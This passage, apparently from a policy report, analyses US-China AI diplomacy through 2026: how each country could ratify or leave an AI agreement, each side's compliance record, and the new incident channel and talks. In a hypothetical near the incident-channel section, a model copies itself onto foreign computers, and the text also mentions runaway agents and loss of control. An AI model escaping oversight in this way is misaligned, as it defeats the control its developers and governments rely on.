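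| September 2025 | Trump offered AI verification for a treaty with over 180 members | Partly: it would probably need an international body |
| February 2026 | Kratsios rejected efforts that are symbolic or reduce self-determination | No, if taken literally |
| February 2026 | Voted against the UN scientific panel | Partly: a global body, but one that only advises |
| September 2026 | Led G20 ministers to the Carolina Principles | Yes: many states, no new body |
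| November 2026 | Bessent defended risk talks with China | Yes |

Most of the statements that fit are the more recent ones. The agreement with China on an alert channel is stronger evidence than any speech because it is something the government did. In September 2025, Axios (2025) warned that the United States might stay out of any global agreement on AI disasters. A year later, the United States had agreed to share warnings with China, its main rival, without involving an international body.

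However, the claim is only about who may take part in negotiations, which leaves open what they may agree to. Since 2025, the United States has accepted several texts that promote AI and one channel for exchanging warnings. It has not accepted a limit on American models from anyone, in any forum. Trump's reason for avoiding guardrails, that they could make the United States lose its lead, would apply to a bilateral treaty with China as much as to a UN treaty, and might apply more, since China is the country that would catch up.

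The request to the G20 could also make a later US draft harder to implement. An agreement on testing frontier models would need a national authority in each country to carry it out, and Washington might persuade other governments not to create one. The White House official spoke of "new regulatory organizations to oversee AI development", which could mean international bodies, national ones or both.

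### The case for an American draft

The strongest reason for the United States to write the draft is its knowledge of dangerous capabilities. American companies usually reach these capabilities first, and in the Action Plan the administration called the risks in American models a likely preview of what adversaries will have. A government that can test those models early is better placed than any other to say which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them. CAISI already does such work, including on Kimi K3.

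One objection is that CAISI depends on the developers' cooperation, because it works "in partnership with" them, according to the Action Plan. This is a fair objection to relying on American enforcement but a weaker one to American drafting, because other states can check a written technical definition themselves.

The next advantage is allies, since the 54 states behind the military declaration and the members of the testing network already use some American terms, and several of them could supply technical staff for a negotiation. The Trump administration has reduced this advantage by threatening tariffs on partners that do not follow its export controls, and at Chapel Hill officials held up the European Union as an example of how not to regulate. European governments might still accept an American text that covered only frontier model testing, since it would probably require less of their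 companies than EU law already does.

The United States also has more drafting experience than China. It drafted the Cold War treaties of the 1960s and 1970s with Moscow, and later wrote the 2023 declaration, the 2024 resolution and, most recently, the Carolina Principles. The AI texts are all non-binding. The treaties were binding, but Moscow could veto every line, which is an argument for a joint draft more than for an American one.

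### The case against

The main objection to the United States leading the drafting is its inconsistency. Within three months, it went from chairing a network on AI safety to dismissing the subject in Paris. The administration that warned against partnering with authoritarian governments in 2025 opened a dialogue on AI with Beijing in 2026. Any delegation that received an American draft would have to ask which of these policies it reflected and how long that policy would last.

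The American reply is that a government may change its policy as it learns. Models became far more capable between February 2025 and late 2026, and it would be strange if policy had stayed the same. The Trump administration's earlier scepticism may even help. It is hard to suspect of regulating for its own sake, so if it asked for a limit, other states would have some reason to think it had seen something alarming. They might also suspect that the limit was aimed at their own companies. To allay that suspicion, the draft would have to restrict American companies first, which Trump has said he is reluctant to do.

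Divisions inside the administration are another difficulty. Curi reports that OSTP and the Commerce Department compete for influence over AI policy, though a White House spokesperson called this "fake news". Kratsios at OSTP has given the speeches against global governance, but Commerce runs CAISI and the export controls, and Bessent at the Treasury made the public case for talks with China. A drafting team would need all three agencies. American governments have often negotiated well despite such rivalries, as they did on the NPT, but in that case the president wanted a treaty.

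Foreign governments may also suspect that an American draft is meant to promote American products. The Action Plan calls for exporting American hardware, models and standards together to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". If a treaty then defined safe AI by American test results, a buyer in Jakarta or Nairobi could fairly ask whether the definition was written for safety or to help American companies sell AI. Fluegel sees the commercial motive as useful, at least for biological weapons, because the chance to export American AI could keep a president interested in a slow negotiation that he would otherwise abandon. That may work where other countries want the product, but it would not help much with a limit on frontier training, which gives American companies nothing to sell.

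The United States could weaken some of these objections with little effort by publishing its framework for reviewing frontier models. Other governments would then know what it asks of American companies before it makes any requests of foreign ones.

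## Whether either government could bind itself

Even if Washington published its framework for reviewing frontier models, the next president could replace it. Domestic law greatly affects whether a government can commit itself, because it determines who must approve an agreement, what the agreement can require of private companies, and who can end it.

### Three American routes

American lawyers use "treaty" more narrowly than international lawyers do, to mean an agreement that two-thirds of the Senate has approved. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide for members of Congress, describes the alternatives. A congressional-executive agreement, such as the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), rests on an ordinary law passed by both houses. A sole executive agreement, such as the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War, rests on the president's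 own constitutional powers. All three kinds bind the United States under international law. By most estimates, more than nine in ten American international agreements are executive agreements of some type.

No court has ruled on which subjects require a treaty. Presidents have usually sent arms control agreements to the Senate, but in 1972 Congress approved the first limits on American and Soviet nuclear missiles by ordinary law. A 1961 statute generally bars the president from accepting militarily significant limits on American forces or weapons without a treaty or an act of Congress. The statute might cover a cap on military AI models, but probably not a requirement to test commercial ones.

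### A testing agreement on each route

Suppose the United States and China agree that no company may release a frontier model until a government body has tested it for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities. The American testing office, CAISI, depends on companies' cooperation, so Washington would need a new legal power to keep this promise.

If the president chose a treaty, he would send the text to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which can hold it indefinitely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). If the committee released it, senators could amend the text or attach conditions. Two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote, would then have to approve it before the president could ratify it.

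Ratification alone would probably not bind any company. Some treaty provisions are self-executing, meaning that courts apply them as federal law without further legislation. But the Senate often declares that a treaty is not self-executing, and lower courts have said that provisions creating crimes or spending money need an act of Congress. A testing agreement would need money for the testers and, most likely, penalties for companies that ignored them. So the treaty route involves two votes, one on the treaty and one on a law to carry it out.

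After the Senate approves a treaty, Congress can take a long time to pass the law implementing it. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998. For that year and a half, the United States had to give other members information about its chemical industry but had no law compelling companies to provide it.

A congressional-executive agreement would be simpler, because a single law could approve the agreement, give CAISI its powers and set fines. The law would need a majority in the House, the president's signature and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Some senators would object to bypassing the treaty process. When approving several arms control treaties, the Senate declared that it would consider militarily significant limits only as treaties.

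A sole executive agreement needs no vote in Congress. The president could promise to share test results with Beijing and could order federal agencies to buy only tested models. He could not make Google or Anthropic wait for a test before releasing a model unless an existing law gave him that power. In his 2023 order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial production, but only to require reports from developers, which is a much weaker requirement than making them wait for permission.

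In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court limited a president's power to enforce a treaty obligation alone. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of a group of Mexican prisoners, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that the treaty obligation was not self-executing and that a presidential memorandum could not turn it into domestic law, and Texas executed José Medellín, one of the prisoners, that August.

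### How a president gets out

The US Constitution explains how to make treaties but not how to leave them. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Courts also dismissed later challenges, including one to George W. Bush's exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In practice, presidents now leave treaties without asking Congress.

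In 2018 the Justice Department argued that Trump could leave NAFTA without Congress, because the law approving it did not restrict him. In 2020 it argued that Congress could not even require 120 days' notice before he left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another's territory. No court has tested either opinion. Sole executive agreements are the easiest to end, since nobody seriously disputes that a president can cancel one.

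A domestic law is much harder to cancel. If a president abandoned a testing agreement with China, the statute requiring American companies to submit their models would stay in force until Congress repealed it. The president could enforce it weakly, but could not revoke it on his first day, as Trump revoked Biden's order. A foreign government that wants an American promise to last may therefore get more assurance from the implementing law than from the treaty.

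Some evidence suggests that the treaty form also helps. Julian Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) compared how long thousands of American agreements made between 1982 and 2012 stayed in force, and found that treaties outlasted executive agreements. This may be partly because presidents seek Senate approval only for promises they expect to keep.

### The Senate's record

President Clinton was the first world leader to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in September 1996, and he sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take it up for almost two years. After Democrats threatened to hold up other business, the majority leader, Trent Lott, offered a quick vote, confident that he had the votes to defeat the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test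 Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, the White House realized within days that it would lose. In a letter, 62 senators said they preferred to delay the vote, but changing the schedule required all 100 to agree, and a few conservatives refused.

On October 13, 1999, the Senate voted 48 to 51 on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with one senator answering "present". That was 19 votes short of the required two-thirds majority. Opponents argued that the treaty could not be verified and that American warheads would become less reliable without tests. Majority Leader Trent Lott denied that party politics had played any part, though the vote was almost entirely along party lines, with only four Republicans in favour.

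In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the first security treaty it had voted down since the Treaty of Versailles nearly 80 years before. Such defeats are rare because the Senate usually doesn't vote on treaties that lack the support to pass.

That is what happened to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. President Reagan rejected the 1982 text mainly because of its rules on seabed mining. Other governments renegotiated those rules in 1994 to meet American objections, and the United States signed the new agreement. The Foreign Relations Committee recommended approval in two Congresses, most recently in December 2007, but the full Senate never voted (Congressional Research Service, *Implementing Agreements Under the United Nations Convention*, 2026). In 2012, 34 senators pledged to vote no, just enough to block it, even though the Navy and the business community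 were among its strongest supporters (Brookings, *Outlaw of the Sea*). The United Nations' *Treaties Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) lists 172 parties to the convention.

This is the most discouraging case for anyone negotiating with Washington, because other states gave the United States most of what it had asked for and it still did not join. The United States may not join the 2023 High Seas Treaty either. It signed the treaty that September, and Biden sent it to the Senate in December 2024, but the Senate had still not acted when the treaty entered into force in January 2026. In 2012 a UN convention on the rights of disabled people, modelled largely on American law, failed in the Senate because the vote of 61 to 38 fell short of the required two-thirds.

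The Senate does approve some treaties. It approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, and in 2010 it approved New START, a nuclear treaty with Russia, by 71 to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. It also approved a 1995 UN agreement on ocean fish stocks, which builds on the Law of the Sea convention, within about a year of signature. A narrow, technical AI treaty would probably have a better chance than a broad one, especially if it created no international body with power over American companies.

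### What the 2026 midterms changed

Before the November 2026 elections, Republicans held 53 Senate seats and the Democratic caucus held 47 (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*). The Democratic caucus gained nine seats and will hold 56 from January 2027 (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*), while Republicans will hold 44.

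| Route | Votes needed from January 2027 | Force on companies | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 senators if all vote, so at least 11 Republicans | Probably none without a further law | President gives notice; the further law stays |
| Congressional-executive agreement | House majority, normally 60 senators (at least 4 Republicans), president's signature | Direct, if the law includes it | President can probably give notice unless the law forbids it; the law stays |
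| Sole executive agreement | None | Only what existing law allows | President cancels it |

In the old Senate, a treaty backed by every Democrat would have needed 20 Republicans. It would now need 11, which is much more realistic and fewer than voted for New START or for the Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases. But 34 senators can still block a treaty, so Republicans can do it without any Democrats.

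Democrats will also take over the Foreign Relations Committee, so a chairman like Helms could no longer block a treaty they wanted. But only the president can negotiate and ratify treaties. They also couldn't easily impose a testing law on him, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, including 67 senators, as many as a treaty needs.

Until January 2029, an agreement depends on Trump wanting one. If he did, he might win the votes more easily than a Democratic president would, since some Republicans who would reject a Democrat's deal with Beijing might accept his. Some Democrats might hold out for stricter terms, but most seem unlikely to vote against safety tests.

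### How China ratifies

The same agreement would go through a shorter process in China. Under a 1990 law on treaties, the State Council, China's cabinet, submits important agreements to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body of about 170 members. The committee must ratify political treaties, treaties that conflict with existing Chinese law, and any others whose parties have agreed to require ratification. Ratification needs only a simple majority of its members. The State Council can approve lesser agreements itself. The WAICO agreement went from signature to ratification in less than four months.

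China's party leadership approves important treaties before they reach the legislature's Standing Committee, and there is no publicly known case of the committee voting one down. A 2023 law puts foreign relations under the leadership of the Communist Party, and Xi chairs the party commission that handles foreign affairs.

China has signed treaties that it has never ratified, including the main UN covenant on civil and political rights, signed in 1998, and the test ban treaty, signed even earlier. These delays almost certainly reflect the leadership's wishes rather than resistance in the legislature. For a foreign partner, the effect is much the same as that of an American delay, except that nobody can count votes to judge how close ratification is.

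Beijing could also impose a testing rule on its companies faster than Washington could. A ministry or the internet regulator could issue one without winning over an opposition party, and no company could realistically expect a court to strike it down. Beijing would still have to give a body the power to test unreleased models.

Ending the agreement would be just as easy. The Standing Committee can withdraw from a treaty as well as ratify one, and party leaders could quietly tell regulators to stop enforcing a rule. Under the 2023 law, carrying out treaties also must not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests, which would give officials a broad excuse for not complying. The United States has a comparable way out, because Congress can override a treaty in domestic law by passing a later law that contradicts it, though the country would then be violating its international obligations.

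### China's record

Critics most often cite the South China Sea. In 1996, China ratified the Law of the Sea convention, which requires arbitration for many disputes. The Philippines brought a case against China in 2013. On July 12, 2016, five arbitrators unanimously found that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the sea, and that it had violated Philippine rights in waters near the Philippine coast. China refused to take part in the case, called the award null and void, and has never accepted it.

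China answers that the case was really about sovereignty over islands, which the convention does not cover, and about sea boundaries, which China had excluded from arbitration in 2006, as the convention allows. The arbitrators rejected nearly all of these objections, and the convention gave them the authority to do so. Chinese officials have a stronger case when they accuse Washington of a double standard. The United States has never joined the convention, and it refused to comply when the International Court of Justice ruled against it in 1986 for supporting rebels in Nicaragua. Neither country is likely to let an outside tribunal decide whether it has broken an AI agreement.

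China's record at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which it joined in 2001, is better. Other members have brought around fifty cases against it. After losing a case in 2014 over its limits on rare earth exports, China removed the quotas and export duties within a year. *Paper Compliance* (2014), a review of the earlier cases by the legal scholar Timothy Webster, found that China had generally changed the measures it lost over, though sometimes in ways that did little to open its market. For example, a WTO panel ruled against China over electronic payments in 2012, but no American card network received a licence to process domestic payments in yuan until 2020.

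American trade officials also complain more broadly that China follows individual WTO rulings while its subsidies and state direction of the economy defeat the purpose of the system. China replies that it cut its average tariff from about 15 percent to below 10 percent, as it had promised. It can also point out that the United States has never amended a copyright law that a WTO panel ruled against in 2000, and that it shut down the WTO's appeals body in 2019 by vetoing new judges.

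The arms control evidence is thinner, because China has accepted few limits on its own forces. The worst incident came soon after it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold about 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for uranium centrifuges, to a Pakistani nuclear laboratory that international inspectors could not visit. Washington decided against sanctions after Beijing publicly promised in May 1996 not to help such facilities again. It never became clear how much China's leaders had known about the sale. This matters because an AI agreement would depend on Beijing controlling its AI companies.

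In 2020 the US State Department said that activity at China's Lop Nur test site raised concerns that China might be secretly carrying out very small nuclear tests. China called the accusation groundless. Outsiders could not confirm or rule out such tests, because small enough ones are hard to detect from a distance.

Chinese diplomats compare all this with American withdrawals. Since 2001 the United States has announced its exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Open Skies Treaty, the nuclear deal with Iran and the climate agreements. It had a strong case for leaving at least the intermediate-range treaty, which Russia had been violating. China has not withdrawn from any major arms control treaty that it joined, but it has joined none that caps its nuclear arsenal.

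### Open exits and hidden breaches

American promises are relatively easy to monitor. The State Department must send Congress the texts of executive agreements and of significant non-binding ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*. Some military and intelligence arrangements are exempt, and the GAO, which audits for Congress, concludes in *International Commitments* (2026) that the department should report more promptly and completely. Still, a president who leaves a treaty normally has to give public notice, and American companies that broke a testing law would have to worry about courts, journalists and their employees.

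China has no opposition party, independent press or independent courts to expose a broken promise. If officials quietly allowed one laboratory to skip its tests, foreigners might never find out, unless technical checks could detect it. But a classified American military model would be nearly as hard for Beijing to see as a Chinese one would be for Washington.

Which weakness matters more depends on what the agreement covers and how long it is meant to last. If the two countries only exchange warnings and test results, an American exit with six months' notice would do China little harm. A hidden Chinese breach of a limit on training could do much more harm, because the United States would keep restricting its own companies without knowing that China was not complying. American withdrawal is the greater risk for an agreement meant to last for decades, which would have to survive five or six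 American presidents.

Drafters could reduce both problems somewhat. Congress could write the testing duty into a statute and require a long notice period before any withdrawal, although the Justice Department might call the notice period unconstitutional. China could publish its testing rules, name the body responsible and let foreign experts see the results.

### Do democracies keep their promises better?

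Political scientists have mostly studied this question with military alliances, because a war shows whether an ally keeps its word. Kurt Taylor Gaubatz's *Democratic States and Commitment in International Relations* (1996) measured how long alliances lasted from the early nineteenth century to the 1960s and found that those between democracies lasted longer than others. Brett Ashley Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) looked at alliances from 1816 to 1944 whose terms required action once a war began. States kept their commitments about three-quarters of the time, and democracies were less likely to break them.

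Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004). They argued that elections bring in new majorities with new preferences, and they found that democracies were less likely to come to an ally's aid in war.

*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), by Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel, tested how new leaders affected alliances between 1919 and 1989. Autocracies became more likely to abandon their alliances when a leader with a different base of supporters took power, but the study found no such effect in democracies. These findings cast some doubt on the common view that American promises are weak because of elections while Chinese ones are safe because Xi stays in office. China has not had a change of leader since 2012, so nobody knows how well its current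 promises would survive one. The American climate reversals do not fit the study's finding about democracies, though climate agreements are not alliances and the data end in 1989.

Outside military affairs, there is less evidence that democracy makes governments keep their commitments. Beth Simmons, in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), studied governments that promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain foreign payments. Countries with a strong rule of law kept the promise more often, but democracy by itself did not help and may have hurt. Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) re-examined the same promise and found that much of the apparent compliance arose because the governments that signed were mostly those already inclined to comply. The same caution applies to China's climate pledges and the American military AI declaration, which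 asked each government to do little that it was not already planning to do.

None of these studies covers a promise to hold back a technology like AI, and an average across dozens of countries is a weak guide to two as unusual as the United States and China. Leeds's 2003 study also found that major powers broke their alliance commitments more often than smaller states did, presumably because they had less to fear from the allies they let down.

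## What the two governments have agreed with each other

American and Chinese officials have held talks about AI since 2024, but neither government seems to have published a bilateral text on the subject. Most of what outsiders know comes from readouts, the accounts that each government publishes after a meeting without needing the other's approval. When both readouts contain the same words, negotiators probably agreed on them. A government can later deny making a promise that appears only in the other's readout.

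### Shared texts with many signatures

The United States and China first endorsed the same text on frontier AI risk on November 1, 2023, at a summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park. Britain led the drafting of the text, the Bletchley Declaration, and 28 countries and the European Union endorsed it. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration is not binding and sets no standard for testing. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies to test new models before release.

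Two weeks later, President Biden and President Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Each side announced this in its own readout.

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one led by the United States and the other by China. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution. The American one, adopted on March 21 with more than 120 co-sponsors, calls on governments not to use AI systems that they cannot operate in line with human rights law. The Chinese one followed on July 1 with more than 140 co-sponsors and calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The United States co-sponsored it even though China regularly uses such language to object to American export controls.

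Each government therefore accepted a text that the other had drafted, including a passage it would rather have left out. But the resolutions only make recommendations, and neither covers military uses.

### Geneva and Lima

The two governments held their only formal AI talks of the Biden years in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Foreign Ministry's head of North American affairs led the Chinese one. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting. In its readout, the White House said that American officials had raised China's misuse of AI, while Beijing said that its officials had objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology.

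Biden and Xi made more progress at their last meeting, in Lima on November 16, 2024. Both governments reported that the two presidents had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The governments issued no joint document, but their wording matched closely enough that officials must have agreed on it beforehand.

The Lima sentence is still the most specific statement the two countries have both made about AI and weapons. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warning systems and intelligence analysis on which a president would base that decision. Neither government explained how the other could check that it was keeping the promise. The promise was new for China but not for the United States, which had already made it, as had Britain and France.

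### The talks restart in Beijing

The two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety when Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Reuters reported on July 21 that these would be the first official AI talks under Trump (Asia Times, 2026).

The May meeting also showed that the two sides can coordinate their language. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of May 17 describes a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and Fudan University (2026) quotes almost the same phrase in its account of the visit. Chinese officials have repeated it since. The meeting produced no comparable phrase on AI. Fudan's account says the visit brought AI into a more practical framework, but DigiChina's forum of specialists in science and technology ties, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they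 left unresolved*, described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

The two sides' reasons for talking were not very friendly. Former American officials told Chow that talks on AI safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead. Neither motive rules out an agreement. The Americans and Soviets also learned a good deal about each other's forces while negotiating over them. But a government that expects the other side to collect intelligence will be careful about what it brings to the talks.

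### One agreement in two vocabularies

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng prepared the September summit during talks the weekend before. The talks were mainly about trade, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the discussion of AI within "consultations on economic and trade issues". According to Sing Tao Daily (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline and wanted a common understanding of major risks such as runaway AI agents.

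Xi was in Washington from September 23 to 25. Both governments then published the outcome of the visit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions side by side, and they are nearly identical.

| Point | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
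| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two governments' sentences are so similar that they must have come from a common draft. Each side then changed the name of the technology in its own version.

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term. China's statements do not support this claim. Xinhua's first report of the agreement, *Urgent* (2026), refers only to "artificial intelligence". The title of Xinhua's report on the Foreign Ministry's statements in the following days, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental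 dialogue on AI* (2026), also refers only to AI.

The Trump administration uses "SI", for superintelligence, to refer to the whole technology. For now this is mostly a matter of branding, but it would matter more in a legal text, because researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Such systems may not exist yet, so a duty to report "superintelligence incidents" could cover nothing. A joint draft would need to choose one term and define it.

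China's Foreign Ministry said the two sides also promised at the September summit to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum is about military contacts in general, and it is unclear whether it will deal with AI.

### How the incident channel would work

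Bessent said the channel should let either government promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own AI models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Suppose a Chinese laboratory discovers that a model it was testing has copied itself onto computers in other countries. The laboratory tells its regulator, and an official in Beijing judges the incident serious enough to report to a counterpart in Washington. The American official warns American companies and asks Beijing for technical details that would help them find the copies. If the model were American, Washington would notify Beijing.

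Nearly every step in this example is guesswork. Berkowitz notes that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. EconoTimes reports that public statements do not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The statements also do not specify whether a government must send a warning or whether secret military systems are covered. If criminals in Brazil download a Chinese open-weight model and use it to attack American hospitals, it is unclear whether the incident involves China's model in Bessent's sense, or whether Beijing would know about it first.

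The best public list of what the two governments still need to settle comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It asked people involved in the talks what the November round should achieve. One person close to the Chinese negotiators said the two sides had very little time in September, so they left the concrete questions for the next round. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* argues that the governments should first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They should then decide which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report. It also argues that other countries should have a say.

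These are sensible questions, and negotiators have answered similar ones before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, to which both the United States and China belong, is more detailed and requires members to tell affected states at once about an accident whose radiation could cross a border, and to report the time, place, likely cause and amount released. Governments wrote it within five months of the Chernobyl disaster.

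An AI channel would depend much more than a nuclear one on the honesty of the government sending the warning, because other countries may find an AI accident harder to detect. After Chernobyl, the Soviet government wanted to stay silent but could not for long, because Swedish technicians measured the radiation before Moscow admitted to an accident. A model that escapes from a laboratory may leave no trace that another country would recognize.

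Yuyuan Tantian reports that Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, thinks the federal government may move slowly and that California could go first in building trust and common procedures. Most of the leading American laboratories are in California, so its officials would often hear of an incident early. But the US Constitution bars states from making treaties, and even a lesser agreement with a foreign power may need the consent of Congress.

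### Would China use it?

Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts that the channel will be much use, because China has difficulty sharing information and communicating during crises. In *Triumph or Procrastination?* (Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a collection of short expert comments on the September summit, he calls the progress on AI slight.

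China has tended to withhold contact when it is angry, while Washington sees contact as most useful then. Beijing suspended several military channels in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and restored them only after the 2023 summit near San Francisco. When the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused the Pentagon's request for a call.

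Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, is more hopeful about the September agreements. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on regular contact between officials and on managing crises suggests an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". He was describing the whole summit and did not address Bresnick's point about the AI channel. Still, his argument is somewhat persuasive, because a duty officer with a written procedure may answer a message that a minister would ignore.

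Bresnick's doubt probably applies more to a confrontation than to an accident. Refusing a call about a balloon showed displeasure and did China little harm. If a Chinese model were damaging computers in both countries, refusing to talk would hurt China too. But talking would require Chinese officials to admit a failure to a rival, perhaps before they had told their own superiors. In 2003, China was slow to disclose even the spread of SARS, which threatened its own population first.

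American officials might also hesitate to warn Beijing. Reporting that a model had escaped from its laboratory would reveal what the model could do, and the company that built it would have commercial reasons to say as little as possible. Since the United States has most of the frontier models, it may well be the first to face this choice.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He described this as one of the main achievements of the trip. In the quotations from the interview in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he puts the agreement in three different ways:

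- Humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes".
- The technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first version is far broader than the others. Taken literally, it could cover the automatic guns that both navies use against incoming missiles, which can fire without a person choosing each target. The third might permit a drone to select and attack a single vehicle on its own if a human had ordered the wider operation. None of the three uses the word "control", which both governments used in Lima. That omission matters because a soldier who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision but may not be controlling it.

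China's readout does not confirm any version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and make sure that it "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's own view and does not mention military AI, the dialogue, the incident channel or super intelligence. It does report one agreement between the two sides, to prepare an action plan for their relationship, so it does not leave out joint commitments as a rule.

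Bessent may still be right. Leaders often agree on things in conversation that their staff leave out of a public summary, and what he described fits Xi's general position. China may also be reluctant to discuss its armed forces in a readout. But a negotiator could not safely rely on a promise that only one government has reported. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the promise would work.

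In Lima, the two governments confirmed a narrow promise in matching words. The Shenzhen point is broader but much less firmly agreed.

The presidents also differed in public that day, with Xi calling for coordination on safety and Trump warning that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump's warning was consistent with what his officials had been telling the UN for more than a year.

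### Has the SI Dialogue met?

The dialogue may have held its first session before the presidents announced it, depending partly on what counts as a meeting. In September both governments called the November session the "next" exchange, which implies that one had already taken place. The same week, China's Commerce Ministry called the talks between Bessent and He the two countries' first dialogue on AI, presumably not counting the earlier meeting in Geneva.

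A search found no report that the formal session due in November had taken place by December 5. On October 8, a reporter asked when the first meeting would be held and whether senior officials would attend, and Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to 北京日报. On November 10, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue, The Straits Times reported. Five days after the summit, a photo caption in the Chinese business publication Caixin still described the next round as due in November. Officials may have met in Shenzhen without announcing it, or they may have missed their deadline.

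Mao's answer also suggests that the Foreign Ministry is not running the dialogue. In 2024 diplomats and security officials led the AI talks on both sides. In 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He, who is in charge of trade, have led them, alongside talks on tariffs and farm purchases. Both have their presidents' trust and a record of finishing agreements, which is an advantage. The risk is that AI becomes one more item to trade. A government could hold back on incident reporting to get better terms on soybeans, or drop the subject when a tariff truce collapses.

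### Distillation and chips

The two governments continued to treat each other as opponents in AI while they prepared these talks. On September 8, about two weeks before Xi arrived in Washington, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation from the outputs of American models. The companies included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

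Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the US government in July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). In a sense they were right, since developers everywhere use it and it is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models, so the American complaint is more about broken contracts and lost advantage than about safety.

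Distillation would complicate even a modest agreement on testing. Testing a model and distilling it both involve sending it thousands of questions and keeping the answers, so American companies would be reluctant to give Chinese evaluators such access. The two countries could avoid this problem by each testing its own models and exchanging test methods and results, which seems to be roughly what Bessent has in mind.

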